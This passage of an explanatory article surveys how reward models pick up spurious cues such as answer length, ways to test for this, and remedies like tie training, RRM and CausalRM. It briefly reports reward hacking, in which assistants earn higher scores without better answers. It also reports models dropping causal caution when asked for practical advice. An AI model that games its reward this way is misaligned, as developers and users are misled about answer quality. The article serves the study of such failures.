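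The models trained on single-pair data also learned to tell preferred from rejected answers about 27% better, even though their test scores improved less. Curci and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were exploiting the cues. Some of the gap could instead come from easier comparisons, because a much larger model's answer is often plainly better. Curci and colleagues did not remove the formatting differences and retrain, so the evidence that these cues caused the weaker results is indirect.

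Using more models cannot remove every cue. If stronger models generally write longer answers, for example, answer length will still predict the label.

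## How to test whether a model relies on a cause or a correlate

Curci and colleagues showed that formatting often revealed which answer in a pair was preferred. But a trained model doesn't necessarily rely on every cue in its data. Developers can use several tests to check which cues it relies on. These range from trying the model on a fresh test set, which is easy but a weak test, to editing its internal activations.

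### Fresh and shifted test sets

The weakest test is a fresh split from the same source, which can reveal reliance on chance patterns but not on lasting ones.

A more informative test uses examples in which the suspected feature no longer predicts the label, or predicts the opposite. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions, failed this kind of test. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recounts that Hans was reading the questioner's facial expressions and couldn't answer without seeing a face.

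Reversing a correlation reveals a model's partial reliance on it more clearly than removing the correlation does. Suppose a reward model picks the longer answer in 30% of pairs and the accurate answer in the rest. It will be right 85% of the time when length is unrelated to accuracy, and 70% of the time when the accurate answer is always shorter.

A model may score lower on a shifted test because the new examples are harder or cover other topics, even if it doesn't rely on the suspected cue. Developers can check this by running the same test on a model that never trained on the cue. Murray and colleagues used Qwen2-7B this way when they reworded reasoning questions to test Tülu 3. Developers also have to suspect a feature before they can test for it, though tools such as SURF and TURF can suggest candidates.

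### A paired test with 200 answers

A paired test comes closest to the behavioural definition of treating a feature as causal, because it changes one feature of an input and holds the rest as fixed as possible. For example, a tester could add about 100 words of repetition to each of 200 answers to factual questions, then have a reward model score both versions. If the padded version scored higher in 150 pairs and lower in 50, chance would not be a plausible explanation, because padding with no consistent effect would raise the score in about 100 pairs, with a standard deviation of about 7.

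The size of the effect matters too. If padding raises the score by 0.4 points on average, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a typical padded answer about a 60% chance of beating its original. If replacing a correct name with a wrong one lowers the score by 2 points, padding affects the score a fifth as much as getting the name right.

But the edit may have changed more than length. Repetition can make an answer worse by making it harder to find the main point, or better by clearing up an ambiguity. If a language model wrote the padded versions, it may also have corrected typos. People who compare the versions without knowing the purpose of the test can catch some of these changes. If they find the two versions equally good in 140 pairs, and the reward model still scores the padded version higher in 105 of those, it is probably rewarding something that people don't value.

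Srivastava and colleagues define an ideal edit as one that changes a single attribute and anything it affects, while leaving all other influences on the answer unchanged. If an edit adds padding, for example, any loss of clarity the padding causes is part of its effect, but correcting a typo at the same time is a flaw in the edit.

### Rewriting each answer twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for such flaws by having a language model rewrite each answer twice. It first lengthens a short answer, giving $y_{\text{long}}$, and then shortens that version again, giving $y_{\text{short}}$. The estimated effect of length is the average of

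$$r(x, y_{\text{long}}) - r(x, y_{\text{short}})$$

and the original answer's score is not used. For an answer that starts out long, the two rewrites happen in the opposite order.

Suppose that in the padding test, the extra length added only 0.1 points and correcting typos added 0.3. Comparing the short originals with their padded versions gives the 0.4 above. If the originals had been long and the language model had shortened them, the long version's score minus the short version's would be $0.1 - 0.3 = -0.2$, as if the reward model penalized length. Comparing a long rewrite with a short rewrite gives 0.1 in both cases, because neither has typos.

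To check this on real text, Reber and colleagues added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter should have almost no effect on the score. One of these reviews scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the typos unasked, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite, which began with a vowel again, also scored −5.6. Across the reviews, comparing the first rewrite with the second gave an effect near zero however many typos there were. Comparing the originals with a single rewrite, or comparing the average scores of vowel and consonant reviews, showed a penalty for vowels that grew with the number of typos.

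The researchers then tested several leading reward models. Length appeared to affect scores much more when they compared the average scores of long and short answers than when they rewrote answers twice. They suggest that the reported "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of the simpler method. The difference is a good reason to distrust simple averages, but it doesn't explain the separate observation that assistants write longer answers after training.

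Rewriting twice is also less reliable for length than for typos. The proof assumes that the rewriter's incidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score adds to the feature's effect. But lengthening an answer tends to add content and shortening it tends to remove content, so these changes don't cancel, and people still need to compare the versions.

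### Retraining without the suspect data

A paired test can show that a model relies on a feature, but not what taught the model to rely on it. To find the source, developers can remove the suspect examples, or break the correlation in them, and train again. Murray and colleagues deleted "I hope it is correct" from Tülu 3's training examples and retrained, and the new models never used the sentence.

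Models that differ only in their random seed can behave differently, so one retrained model is weak evidence. Developers should also train a model with the same number of randomly chosen examples removed, to check whether the smaller dataset explains the change. If the habit persists after the suspect examples are removed, they may still have contributed to it, because a habit can have more than one source, as was the case with Tülu 3's denials of true inventions.

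### Changing the feature inside the model

Developers can also edit the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. As *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* describes, a standard reward model turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers $h$, and usually a single linear layer turns these into a score, $r = w \cdot h$. Suppose that padding an answer mostly changes $h$ along one direction, given by a vector $v$ of length 1. A developer can remove that direction by replacing $h$ with $h - (v \cdot h)\,v$, which changes the score by

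$$-(v \cdot h)(w \cdot v)$$

If $v \cdot h$ is 5 for a long answer and $w \cdot v$ is 0.2, the score falls by 1 point. If $w \cdot v$ is zero, the score doesn't change, because the model doesn't use the information about length that $h$ contains.

This test can locate the part of the model responsible for the effect, which a paired test can't, but it depends on finding the right direction. If the padded answers were also more formal, $v$ will also partly represent formality, and removing $v$ will remove both. A model may also represent length along several directions, so a small change after removing one doesn't prove that the model doesn't rely on length. Editing earlier layers can produce activations unlike those from any real answer, which later layers may process strangely. Removing random directions of the same size is a useful control.

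### Invariance across environments

When nobody can edit the feature, or nobody knows which one to edit, data from several environments, such as different hospitals or groups of raters, can help. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use the fact that a label's relationship to its direct causes stays the same when something changes the other variables.

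Peters and colleagues test whether each possible subset of features has the same relationship to the label in all environments. They count as causes only the features that belong to every subset that passes. In one example, a gene's activity varied more when researchers switched off other genes than it did normally. Once they accounted for a second gene's activity, the difference was no longer significant, which made the second gene a plausible cause.

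The main version of the method assumes that no hidden variable affects both the features and the label, and that the environments don't change the label directly. The environments must also differ enough for the method to single out the causes. If they are identical, many subsets of features pass, including sets of correlates.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give an example in which a correlate predicts far better than the cause. A feature $X_1$ causes the label $Y$, and $Y$ causes a second feature $X_2$:

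$$X_1 = N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + N(0, 1)$$

Here $N(0, \sigma^2)$ is independent random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The training data comes from two environments, with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. If they supply equal amounts of data, ordinary least squares on the pooled data puts a weight of 1/16 on $X_1$ and 15/16 on $X_2$. The causal rule predicts $Y$ from $X_1$ alone, with a weight of 1. These are their average squared errors:

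| Environment | Pooled rule | Causal rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Training, $\sigma^2 = 10$** | 0.92 | 10 |
| **Training, $\sigma^2 = 20$** | 0.96 | 20 |
| **New, $\sigma^2 = 0.1$** | 0.88 | 0.1 |
| **New, $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $X_2$ set to 1,000** | About 880,000 | 10 |

Fitting each training environment separately gives $X_2$ a weight of 0.91 in the first and 0.95 in the second. This small difference suggests that the rule may not hold elsewhere. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the common practice of shuffling all the data together before splitting it destroys this information.

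### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues turned this idea into a training method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM). One part of the model, $\Phi$, extracts features from the input, and another part, $w$, makes a prediction from them. IRM looks for features for which the same $w$ is best in every environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \text{ for all } e$$

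where $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. This is hard to solve, so the practical version fixes $w$ at 1 and adds a penalty of strength $\lambda$:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

The gradient is zero if making all the model's outputs slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the loss in that environment. In the example above, the pooled rule's outputs are slightly too large when $\sigma^2 = 10$ and slightly too small when $\sigma^2 = 20$. Both gradients have size 0.59, so the penalties add up to $0.69\lambda$. The causal rule has no penalty, but its total training error is 30, compared with 1.9 for the pooled rule, so its error plus penalty is lower only if $\lambda$ is above about 41. A developer who chose $\lambda$ by the model's error on held-out data from the two training environments would set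 it too low.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that IRM can fail even with unlimited data from each environment. The paper assumes a set of spurious features whose link with the label varies between environments. In the linear case, IRM finds the best invariant rule if there are more environments than spurious dimensions. Otherwise, it relies on spurious features. A reward model that could exploit 50 independent features of style would therefore need at least 51 environments.

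In the non-linear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a bad rule can nearly minimise the penalised loss. The rule behaves almost exactly like the invariant rule on the training data, but like an ordinarily trained model in environments that differ enough. When the correlations reverse, its accuracy is almost zero. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a rule.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods, including IRM, by training 45,900 networks on seven image datasets. Carefully tuned ordinary training matched or beat the state of the art across the datasets. In most of them, changing the environment changed the style of the images but not their relationship to the labels. The comparison is therefore a better guide to everyday shifts than to reversed correlations.

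*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that penalties of this kind can raise the training error enough to hurt performance everywhere. It proposes minimising the penalty only among models that already fit the training data as well as possible. This could help choose between two equally predictive features, but in the example with $X_2$ it would exclude the causal rule, whose training error is more than ten times higher.

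Invariance is still useful for checking a finished model. When a reward model scores one answer one point higher than another, raters should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. If they do so for medical questions but only 55% of the time for jokes, the score may depend on a feature whose link to quality varies, or raters may be less consistent about jokes. Passing this check doesn't prove that the model relies on a cause, because if every group of raters likes long answers, the preference for length will be the same in every environment.

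### What observation alone can't settle

Suppose that length and rating have a correlation of 0.8 in a huge dataset that records nothing else about the answers. Raters may like length, or careful writers may produce answers that are both longer and more accurate, while raters care only about accuracy. Both explanations can produce the same data, so we can't tell which is right by collecting more from the same source. But if someone pads an answer by one standard deviation of length, its expected rating rises by 0.8 standard deviations under the first explanation and not at all under the second.

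Recording accuracy as well helps only under further assumptions, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out for preference data. People who judge different kinds of answers must not differ in unrecorded ways that affect their choices, which is hard to guarantee when users write their own prompts. The data must also include every combination of the features that matter.

Bell and Wang observe that models usually train on a static snapshot of the world, which rules out interventions. After training, however, a developer can easily change an answer's length and score it again to see whether length affects the score. To find out whether length affects quality, the developer needs new judgements of the edited answers, or environments in which length varies for reasons unrelated to quality.

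### Behaviour, representation and stated belief

Saying that a reward model treats length as a cause of quality can mean that it gives padded answers higher scores, that it internally represents length as a cause, or that it states that longer answers are better. One of these can be true without the others. The bird classifiers that Izmailov and colleagues studied contained good information about the birds, but their answers often followed the background. A reward model with a single weight on length is sensitive to length, but that weight does not distinguish a cause from a useful predictor.

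A model's actions can also differ from its statements. In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave language models a simulated system, such as a greenhouse, whose output had dropped. Each model could run 15 experiments on about 25 controls before recommending a fix and explaining the cause. The researchers assigned the controls' causal roles at random, so background knowledge was an unreliable guide.

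The best model, GPT-6 Astra, found a working fix in about 53% of cases, and both a working fix and a correct explanation in 43%. Across all 12 models, only 55% of working fixes came with a correct causal explanation. To count as correct, an explanation had to identify a sign of the hidden cause, the misleading correlates, and the direction of each relevant control's effect, so some explanations that failed were probably partly right.

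A simple program ranked controls by their correlation with output and then tested them. It fixed 51% of cases but described the mechanism poorly, so finding an effective intervention doesn't require a good explanation of why it works. Unlike a reward model trained on fixed comparisons, both the program and the models could run experiments.

### Causal judgements in language models

Language models sometimes state that one thing causes another when the data show no relationship. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, tested this with 1,000 lists of 20 to 100 patients each. In every list, patients who received a treatment recovered at the same rate as those who didn't. If both rates are 40%, for example, the difference is

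$$\Delta P = 0.4 - 0.4 = 0$$

so the treatment's estimated effect is zero. The models rated its effectiveness on a scale on which 0 meant ineffective and 100 totally effective. GPT-4o-Mini averaged 76 and never answered zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 41 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 33, and they answered zero in 4.6% and 20.5% of cases. Ratings were no lower for invented drugs and diseases, so knowledge of real treatments can't explain the error.

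The experiment doesn't establish Carro and colleagues' conclusion that the models reproduce causal language without understanding it. People make the same mistake, and the researchers acknowledge that models may avoid extreme numbers on a rating scale. The instructions also gave the scale as 1 to 100, which may have discouraged zeros.

These models are now old, and Chen and colleagues found that nine of 17 mostly newer models could score at least 96% on simple questions about causes and probabilities when allowed to request data. But newer models don't always do better. On one measure of counterfactual judgement in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 0.20, while the much older GPT-4-Turbo scored 0.75.

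The same model may also describe the same evidence differently depending on what the user wants. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, correlations from workplaces that had adopted AI. None of the evidence supported a causal claim. To count as cautious, a response had to acknowledge this, name a specific problem such as a missing control group, and suggest further checks. Depending on the model, 91.7% to 100% of responses were cautious when the prompt called for academic scrutiny, but only 6.7% to 18.3% were when it called for practical advice.

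Okumura then asked the models to reconsider their practical advice in terms of causal relationships, and 71.4% to 100% of the new responses were cautious. This request strongly hinted at the desired answer, and a model that omits a warning doesn't necessarily believe the correlation is causal. Still, the models could evidently explain the problem and usually didn't when asked for advice. Similarly, a model may answer sensibly when a developer asks whether longer answers are better, yet still pad everything it writes.

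## Which changes to data and training reduce spurious reliance

If a paired test shows that a reward model scores padded answers higher, the right remedy depends on the cause. If the model fitted a chance correlation, more comparisons or stronger regularization may be enough. If long answers are better throughout the data source, the developer has to add something the source lacks, such as comparisons in which the longer answer is not the better one.

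### Remedies for chance correlations

The most direct remedy is to collect more data that is independent in whatever respect varied by chance. If half of all possible raters like bullet points, the share who like them among 20 raters hired at random typically differs from 50% by about 11 percentage points. With 200 raters, the typical difference falls to about 3.5 points. Collecting 100,000 comparisons from the original 20 raters leaves it at about 11 points.

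Regularisation adds a penalty on large weights. In the earlier linear model with 1,000 comparisons, the strongest chance correlation between the label and any of the 10,000 irrelevant features is 0.127. Suppose a real feature has a correlation of 0.5. A ridge penalty of strength 1 halves both weights. This reduces the error from the irrelevant feature on new data from 1.6% of the label's variance to 0.4%, but underusing the real feature adds an error of 6.3%. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights instead moves each weight toward zero by a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.13, the irrelevant feature's weight becomes zero, and underusing the real feature adds an error of only 1.7%.

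Neither penalty distinguishes a strong spurious correlation from a strong real one. If length has a correlation of 0.5 with the label throughout the source data, it survives the penalty just as the real feature does.

Early stopping works in a similar way, because weights start at zero and chance patterns often take longer to fit. The Command A developers, for example, set a one-pass limit. But both early stopping and ridge penalties can make a model rely more on a correlate. In the earlier example where raters judged by accuracy alone, the weight on length was 0.27 after 55 steps and would have fallen to zero with enough training.

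An ensemble averages the scores of several reward models. If each model's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two models' errors have correlation $\rho$, the average of $k$ models has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Averaging five reward models with independent errors reduces the typical error to 45% of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it drops only to 77%, and adding more models can't bring it below 71%. Reward models that start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same comparisons are likely to share many errors. If all five give length a weight of 0.37, their average does too, and using the lowest of the five scores doesn't help either.

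This fits earlier experiments, which, according to the summary in *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), showed that ensembles reduce but do not eliminate reward hacking, in which an assistant earns higher scores without giving better answers. Shared errors are also why combining image networks didn't help in Shah and colleagues' experiments.

### Training on ties

If accurate answers are always long in the data source, the comparisons never show whether length matters by itself. Tie training, which Moya and colleagues proposed to reduce the spurious weights that their theorem predicts, adds comparisons that do:

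1. Find or make pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in spurious features, such as an answer and a padded copy of it.
2. Pick the "winner" of each pair by tossing a coin.
3. Mix these pairs with the ordinary comparisons and train with the usual DPO or reward-model loss.

Let $m$ be the margin, meaning the padded answer's score minus the original's. Half the time the coin favours the padded answer, which gives a loss of $-\log\sigma(m)$, and half the time it favours the original, which gives $-\log\sigma(-m)$. The average loss and its slope are

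$$\ell(m) = -\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big], \qquad \ell'(m) = \tfrac12\big[\sigma(m) - \sigma(-m)\big] = \tfrac12\tanh\frac{m}{2}$$

The slope has the same sign as $m$, so training always moves the margin toward zero. For example, if the margin is 2, a label that favours the padded answer pushes it up with a strength of only 0.12, because the model already rates that result as likely. A label that favours the original, which the model rates as unlikely, pushes it down with a strength of 0.88. The two labels are equally likely to occur, so the margin falls on average.

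Both answers are equally accurate, so accuracy doesn't contribute to the margin. The model can therefore shrink the margin only by giving less weight to the features that differ. It still needs ordinary comparisons to learn that accuracy is good.

We can see the effect in the earlier example where a reward model measures accuracy badly and ends up with weights of 0.33 on accuracy and 0.37 on length. Suppose 30% of the data now consists of ties that match in measured accuracy, and that length differences in the ties have five times their usual variance. The small-weight formula then gives:

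| | No ties | 30% ties |
|---|---|---|
| **Weight on accuracy** | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| **Weight on length** | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| **Average lead of better answers, correlation as in training** | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| **Average lead of better answers, correlation reversed** | 0.015 | 0.17 |

The model does slightly worse on data from the training source, where length helped predict the raters' choices, but much better on data where that correlation reverses. It gives more weight to accuracy because it no longer uses length as a proxy for it.

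### The hotel test with ties

Moya and colleagues tried this on the hotel task, in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct learned to rely on irrelevant details such as lobby size. They added ties, pairs of hotels with nearly equal quality, to the 5,000 ordinary comparisons until ties made up 30% of the mixture. In informative ties, a randomly chosen hotel had the most attractive irrelevant details and the other had the least attractive. In uninformative ties, the details followed the small remaining difference in quality.

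| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No ties** | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| **Uninformative ties** | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| **Informative ties** | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Uninformative ties added just as many pairs as informative ones, so extra data alone can't explain the advantage of informative ties. But uninformative ties still produced more than half of the gain on the reversed test. The researchers suggest that the random labels and slight quality differences in these pairs act as weak regularisation.

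A model that ignored the irrelevant details would score about the same on all three tests. The model trained on informative ties still scored almost ten points higher with the correlation kept than with it removed, so it probably still relies on those details to some extent. That reliance doesn't explain why it also scored higher with the correlation reversed than with it removed.

In a separate experiment with five repeats, accuracy on the reversed test rose from 64.1% without ties to 86.4% when half the pairs were ties, and the first 10% of ties produced about half of that gain. The small neural network had stayed at about 25% on its reversed test however many ordinary comparisons it received, but it reached about 70% when a quarter of its data was ties.

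### Who decides that two answers are equally good?

One objection is that the method relies on the same human judgement that is in doubt. Raters who overvalue length may call a long, slightly worse answer equal to a short, better one.

Moya and colleagues accept that exactly equal quality is hard to verify, but argue that the difference in quality only has to be small compared with the difference in spurious features. In their linear simulations, ties with small random differences in causal features still shrank the spurious weights about as much as predicted.

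That reply covers random mistakes better than systematic ones. Suppose raters call two answers equal when an extra 100 words makes up for a loss of 0.2 units of accuracy. A zero margin on those pairs requires

$$w_L - 0.2\,w_A = 0$$

where $w_L$ is the weight on 100 words and $w_A$ the weight on one unit of accuracy. Training then pulls the weight on length toward 0.2 times the weight on accuracy, which is the raters' own exchange rate, rather than toward zero. This could still be a large improvement for a model that had learned to rely on length more than its raters do, but it can't remove a preference that the raters share.

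Random labels have an advantage over asking the same raters to pick a winner in each close pair. Biased raters would tend to pick the longer answer, which would teach the model to favour length. A developer can also judge ties more carefully than the other data, or avoid having to judge them by making edits that clearly don't affect quality.

Developers don't need to identify the spurious feature if the tied answers differ in many ways. Two equally good answers by different writers may differ in length, tone and formatting, and training on such pairs weakens the model's reliance on all three. So far, though, the tests have used artificial features and small models. Moya and colleagues describe natural preference data as an important next step.

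### Choosing the most useful ties

A tie on which the model's margin is zero teaches it nothing, because the slope of the loss is zero there. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) use this to pick a small number of ties from a larger pool. They first train a model without ties and measure its margin on every tie in the pool. They then keep the ties with the largest margins in either direction and train a new model from scratch on the ordinary comparisons plus those ties.

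They prove that, under a linear model with normally distributed feature differences, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to

$$m\tanh\frac{m}{2}$$

A tie with a margin of 2 should therefore help about 12 times as much as one with a margin of 0.5. The result assumes that each tie changes the model only slightly. Estimating each tie's effect from gradients and curvature took more computation and generally did no better.

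The language-model tests used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, 5,000 ordinary comparisons and a pool of 2,000 ties. On a new version of the hotel task, the model trained without ties scored 30.5% when the correlation was reversed. It scored 74.6% with 500 randomly chosen ties and 92.1% with 500 selected ties. In another task, the preferred answer was always the safe one, but it usually contained more blue-diamond emojis too. On the reversed test for that task, the model scored 59.3% with 500 random ties and 68.4% with 500 selected ties. Training with 300 selected ties on the hotel task, or 500 on the emoji task, produced higher scores than training with 750 random ones.

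The researchers repeated the experiment once with a larger model, Qwen3-4B. On hotels, 500 selected ties gave 62.6%, about the same as 1,000 random ties.

Going from 750 ties to 300 cuts the total number of training pairs by only about 8%, and selecting the ties requires a model already trained without them. The method makes most sense when a developer already has such a model and wants to correct a habit in it. Even then, retraining from the start may be necessary. Adding all 2,000 hotel ties to the existing model gave 80.2% on the reversed test, compared with 95.3% for a model trained from the start.

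Removing the shortcut can also reduce accuracy on the original source. With the whole pool, accuracy on ordinary emoji comparisons fell from 96.1% to 92.6%, but it did not fall on hotels.

All the ties in these experiments came from edits to a known feature that could not affect the correct label. With ordinary answers, a large margin may reflect a real difference in quality, in which case the pair isn't a tie. Selecting the pairs with the largest margins would then favor those wrongly treated as ties. A developer could use the margins to decide which candidates to check, but would still have to check them.

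### Borrowing answers from other prompts

An older way to break a correlation needs no new judgements. Liu and colleagues' RRM ("robust reward model") pairs prompts with answers to other prompts. An answer written for the prompt beats one written for another prompt, and two answers written for other prompts tie.

For the question about South Africa's president, even the short, wrong answer "Jacob Zuma" would beat a long, well-formatted answer about baking bread. The longer, better-formatted answer therefore now loses in many comparisons. These new pairs teach the model to prefer relevant answers, but it can learn to prefer accurate ones only from the original comparisons.

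The researchers started with 700,000 comparisons and added new ones, leaving out pairs that an ordinary reward model they had trained already judged well. This brought the total to 2.4 million. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Most of the gain came from difficult chat questions, where accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6%. Accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

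The change had a larger effect on an assistant trained with DPO on the reward model's choices. Its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, and its answers became about 29% shorter. Without the ties between borrowed answers, the adjusted win rate was still 51.7%, so nearly all the improvement came from the other pairs.

This is weak evidence against tie training. Moya and colleagues point out that two answers borrowed from different prompts differ in content, so their theory doesn't cover such pairs. RRM doesn't require knowing which spurious feature matters, but it needs more than three times as many comparisons and a first reward model to filter them.

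### Rewriting answers to separate length from content

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) took 50,000 comparisons in which the preferred answer was clearly longer and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers in two ways. Some rewrites changed the length but kept the meaning. Others kept the length but made the content worse, for instance by removing details. This produced about 945,000 new pairs.

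They then found that in 47% of comparisons, an existing reward model usually changed its choice when only the length changed. From these comparisons they built about 412,000 training pairs. If the model scored a long answer A above a short answer B, but scored B higher when A was shortened, they labeled B the winner in the new pair. Other pairs trained the model to score an original answer above a worse one of the same length.

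Kim and colleagues tested the original and retrained reward models on human comparisons in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. The original model picked the preferred answer only 24.9% of the time, and the retrained one 49.3%. Retraining therefore removed the systematic bias toward longer answers, but accuracy on these pairs was still no better than chance. Average accuracy on RewardBench was also close to chance, at 50.6% compared with 48.6% before, so the retrained model still didn't measure quality well.

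The way the new labels were chosen may be part of the reason. After A was shortened, a reward model rather than a person rated B higher. If that rating was wrong about the content, training on the new pair passed on the error.

An assistant trained with the corrected reward model nevertheless did better. Its length-adjusted win rate against a Llama 2 model rose from 19.0% to 37.2%, and its average answer was a little over half as long. Without the length adjustment, the win rate rose only from 28.5% to 32.6%. Training only a small set of added weights in the reward model took less compute but left its length bias almost unchanged.

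The experiments with Tülu 3 showed that deleting or rebalancing training examples is simpler than rewriting them when the developer already knows which ones teach the model a habit.

### Giving rare groups more weight

Other methods keep the data and change what the model has to achieve on it. Group-based training divides the examples by label and spurious feature, then gives small groups more weight or minimises the loss in whichever group does worst:

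$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$. In the earlier example with 475 answers in each common group and 25 in each rare one, equal weighting of the groups makes each rare answer count 19 times as much as a common one, so a model can no longer do well by following length.

Weighting requires someone to know the spurious feature and record it for each example, and every combination of feature and label has to occur in the data. Invariant risk minimisation similarly needs data from several suitable environments. The experiments on model size showed that a large model can cancel the effect of weighting by memorising the exceptions, though pretraining can reduce that risk.

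In last-layer retraining, the developer refits only the final layer on balanced data and freezes the rest of the model. This takes less compute than retraining the whole model and makes memorisation less likely. It greatly raised worst-group accuracy in Izmailov and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment.

A developer could do the same with a reward model, using comparisons in which length doesn't predict the winner. This can only work if the earlier layers already represent quality well. Pretraining may give a language model such layers, as it did for the bird network, but the Waterbirds result doesn't show that it does.

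### Making the score independent of length

ODIN, a 2024 method, trains a reward model with two outputs. One learns to correlate with response length, the other learns to be uncorrelated with it, and only the second supplies the reward. The developer has to specify the spurious feature in advance.

Results for ODIN conflict. Liu and colleagues found that an assistant trained with ODIN had a length-adjusted win rate of 48.3%, compared with 33.5% for one trained with the standard reward model. Kim and colleagues rebuilt ODIN on a smaller model and measured 12.2% with ODIN and 19.0% with the standard reward model.

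One possible reason is that a score can be uncorrelated with length and still depend on it. If accuracy and length have a correlation of 0.8 and equal variance, a score that depends only on accuracy also has a correlation of 0.8 with length. To bring that correlation to zero, the model has to give length a weight of −0.8 times its weight on accuracy, which penalises accurate answers for being long. Tie training avoids this problem because it only trains the model to give equally good answers the same score regardless of length.

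### Separating causes inside the reward model

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* proposes CausalRM, a method that doesn't require anyone to name a spurious feature. It divides the model's internal representation of an answer into two parts and computes the reward from only one. A penalty limits how much information that part can carry. A second network tries to predict the raters' choices from the other part, while the main model is trained to prevent this. Another loss stops the model from simply discarding information.

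In the earlier test with the planted phrase "Sure, here is the response:", CausalRM lost 1.7 points of accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset, while a standard reward model lost 11.4. Without the planted phrase, CausalRM was slightly more accurate on those pairs, at 72.3% against 70.6%. An assistant trained with CausalRM answered 74.0% of mathematics problems correctly, compared with 67.8% for one trained with the standard reward model.

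The method may not separate causes from correlates. The phrase predicted the raters' recorded choices, and nothing in the comparisons marks it as spurious, so removing predictive information from the unused part favors encoding the phrase in the part that determines the reward.

The limit on information may explain much of the benefit. InfoRM, an earlier method with such a limit but no division into two parts, lost only 4.0 points in the same test. But the limit isn't a safe remedy by itself. Training with InfoRM reduced the share of mathematics problems an assistant got right from 66.9% to 48.0%. CausalRM's results are promising, but it could not tell which feature should count if a correlate predicted every choice.

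### Asking raters for their reasons

Raters can supply some of the missing information by saying why they chose an answer. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of a robot that has to pick up a large box. In every training comparison the large box is red and the small one blue, so the choice alone doesn't show whether size or colour matters. A rater who adds the reason "because it picks up the large box" makes clear that size matters.

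Their method, ReCouPLe, turns the reason into a list of numbers $\psi$ with a language model, and a run of the robot into another list $\phi$. It then splits $\phi$ into a part that points along $\psi$ and a remainder:

$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel$$

Training makes the contribution of $\phi_\parallel$ to the reward explain the rater's choice. One version also pushes the contribution of $\phi_\perp$ to be equal for the two runs. A looser version only encourages the stated reason to account for more of the difference in reward than everything else does, which suits choices made for several reasons.

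Hwang and colleagues report that their method achieved up to 1.5 times the reward accuracy of the methods they compared it with when correlations changed. On new tasks, policies trained with the learned reward did up to twice as well. The tests used simulated robot tasks, and the method requires a reason for each comparison it is meant to clarify.

The reason doesn't fully rule out spurious reliance, because the network that produces $\phi$ is still learning. If red boxes are always large, the network could satisfy the loss by representing colour along the direction for "large". Training on the same reason with boxes of other colours, or in other tasks, should make that less likely. In language tasks, raters may also give respectable reasons for choices they made partly because of length.

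### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Fault it addresses | What the developer must know or have | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **More independent data** | Chance correlations | New examples, and new raters if their tastes vary | 100 times as many examples make the largest chance correlation 10 times smaller |
| **Regularisation and early stopping** | Chance correlations | Held-out data for choosing the settings | Command A's reward models collapsed on a second pass |
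| **Ensembles** | Errors that differ between models | Several reward models | Reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it |
| **Tie training** | Population-level correlations | Pairs of nearly equal quality | Hotel test with reversed correlation: 64% to 87% |
| **Selective Tie Learning** | Population-level correlations | A pool of reliable ties and a model trained without them | 300 selected hotel ties beat 750 random ones |
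| **Borrowed answers (RRM)** | Features that win regardless of the prompt | Answers to other prompts | Length-adjusted win rate: 33% to 52% |
| **Rewritten answers** | A known feature, such as length | Reliable edits and labels | Agreement with people who chose much shorter answers: 25% to 49% |
| **Group-based training** | Population-level correlations | The spurious feature's value for each example | Helps image classifiers, but large models can memorise the exceptions |
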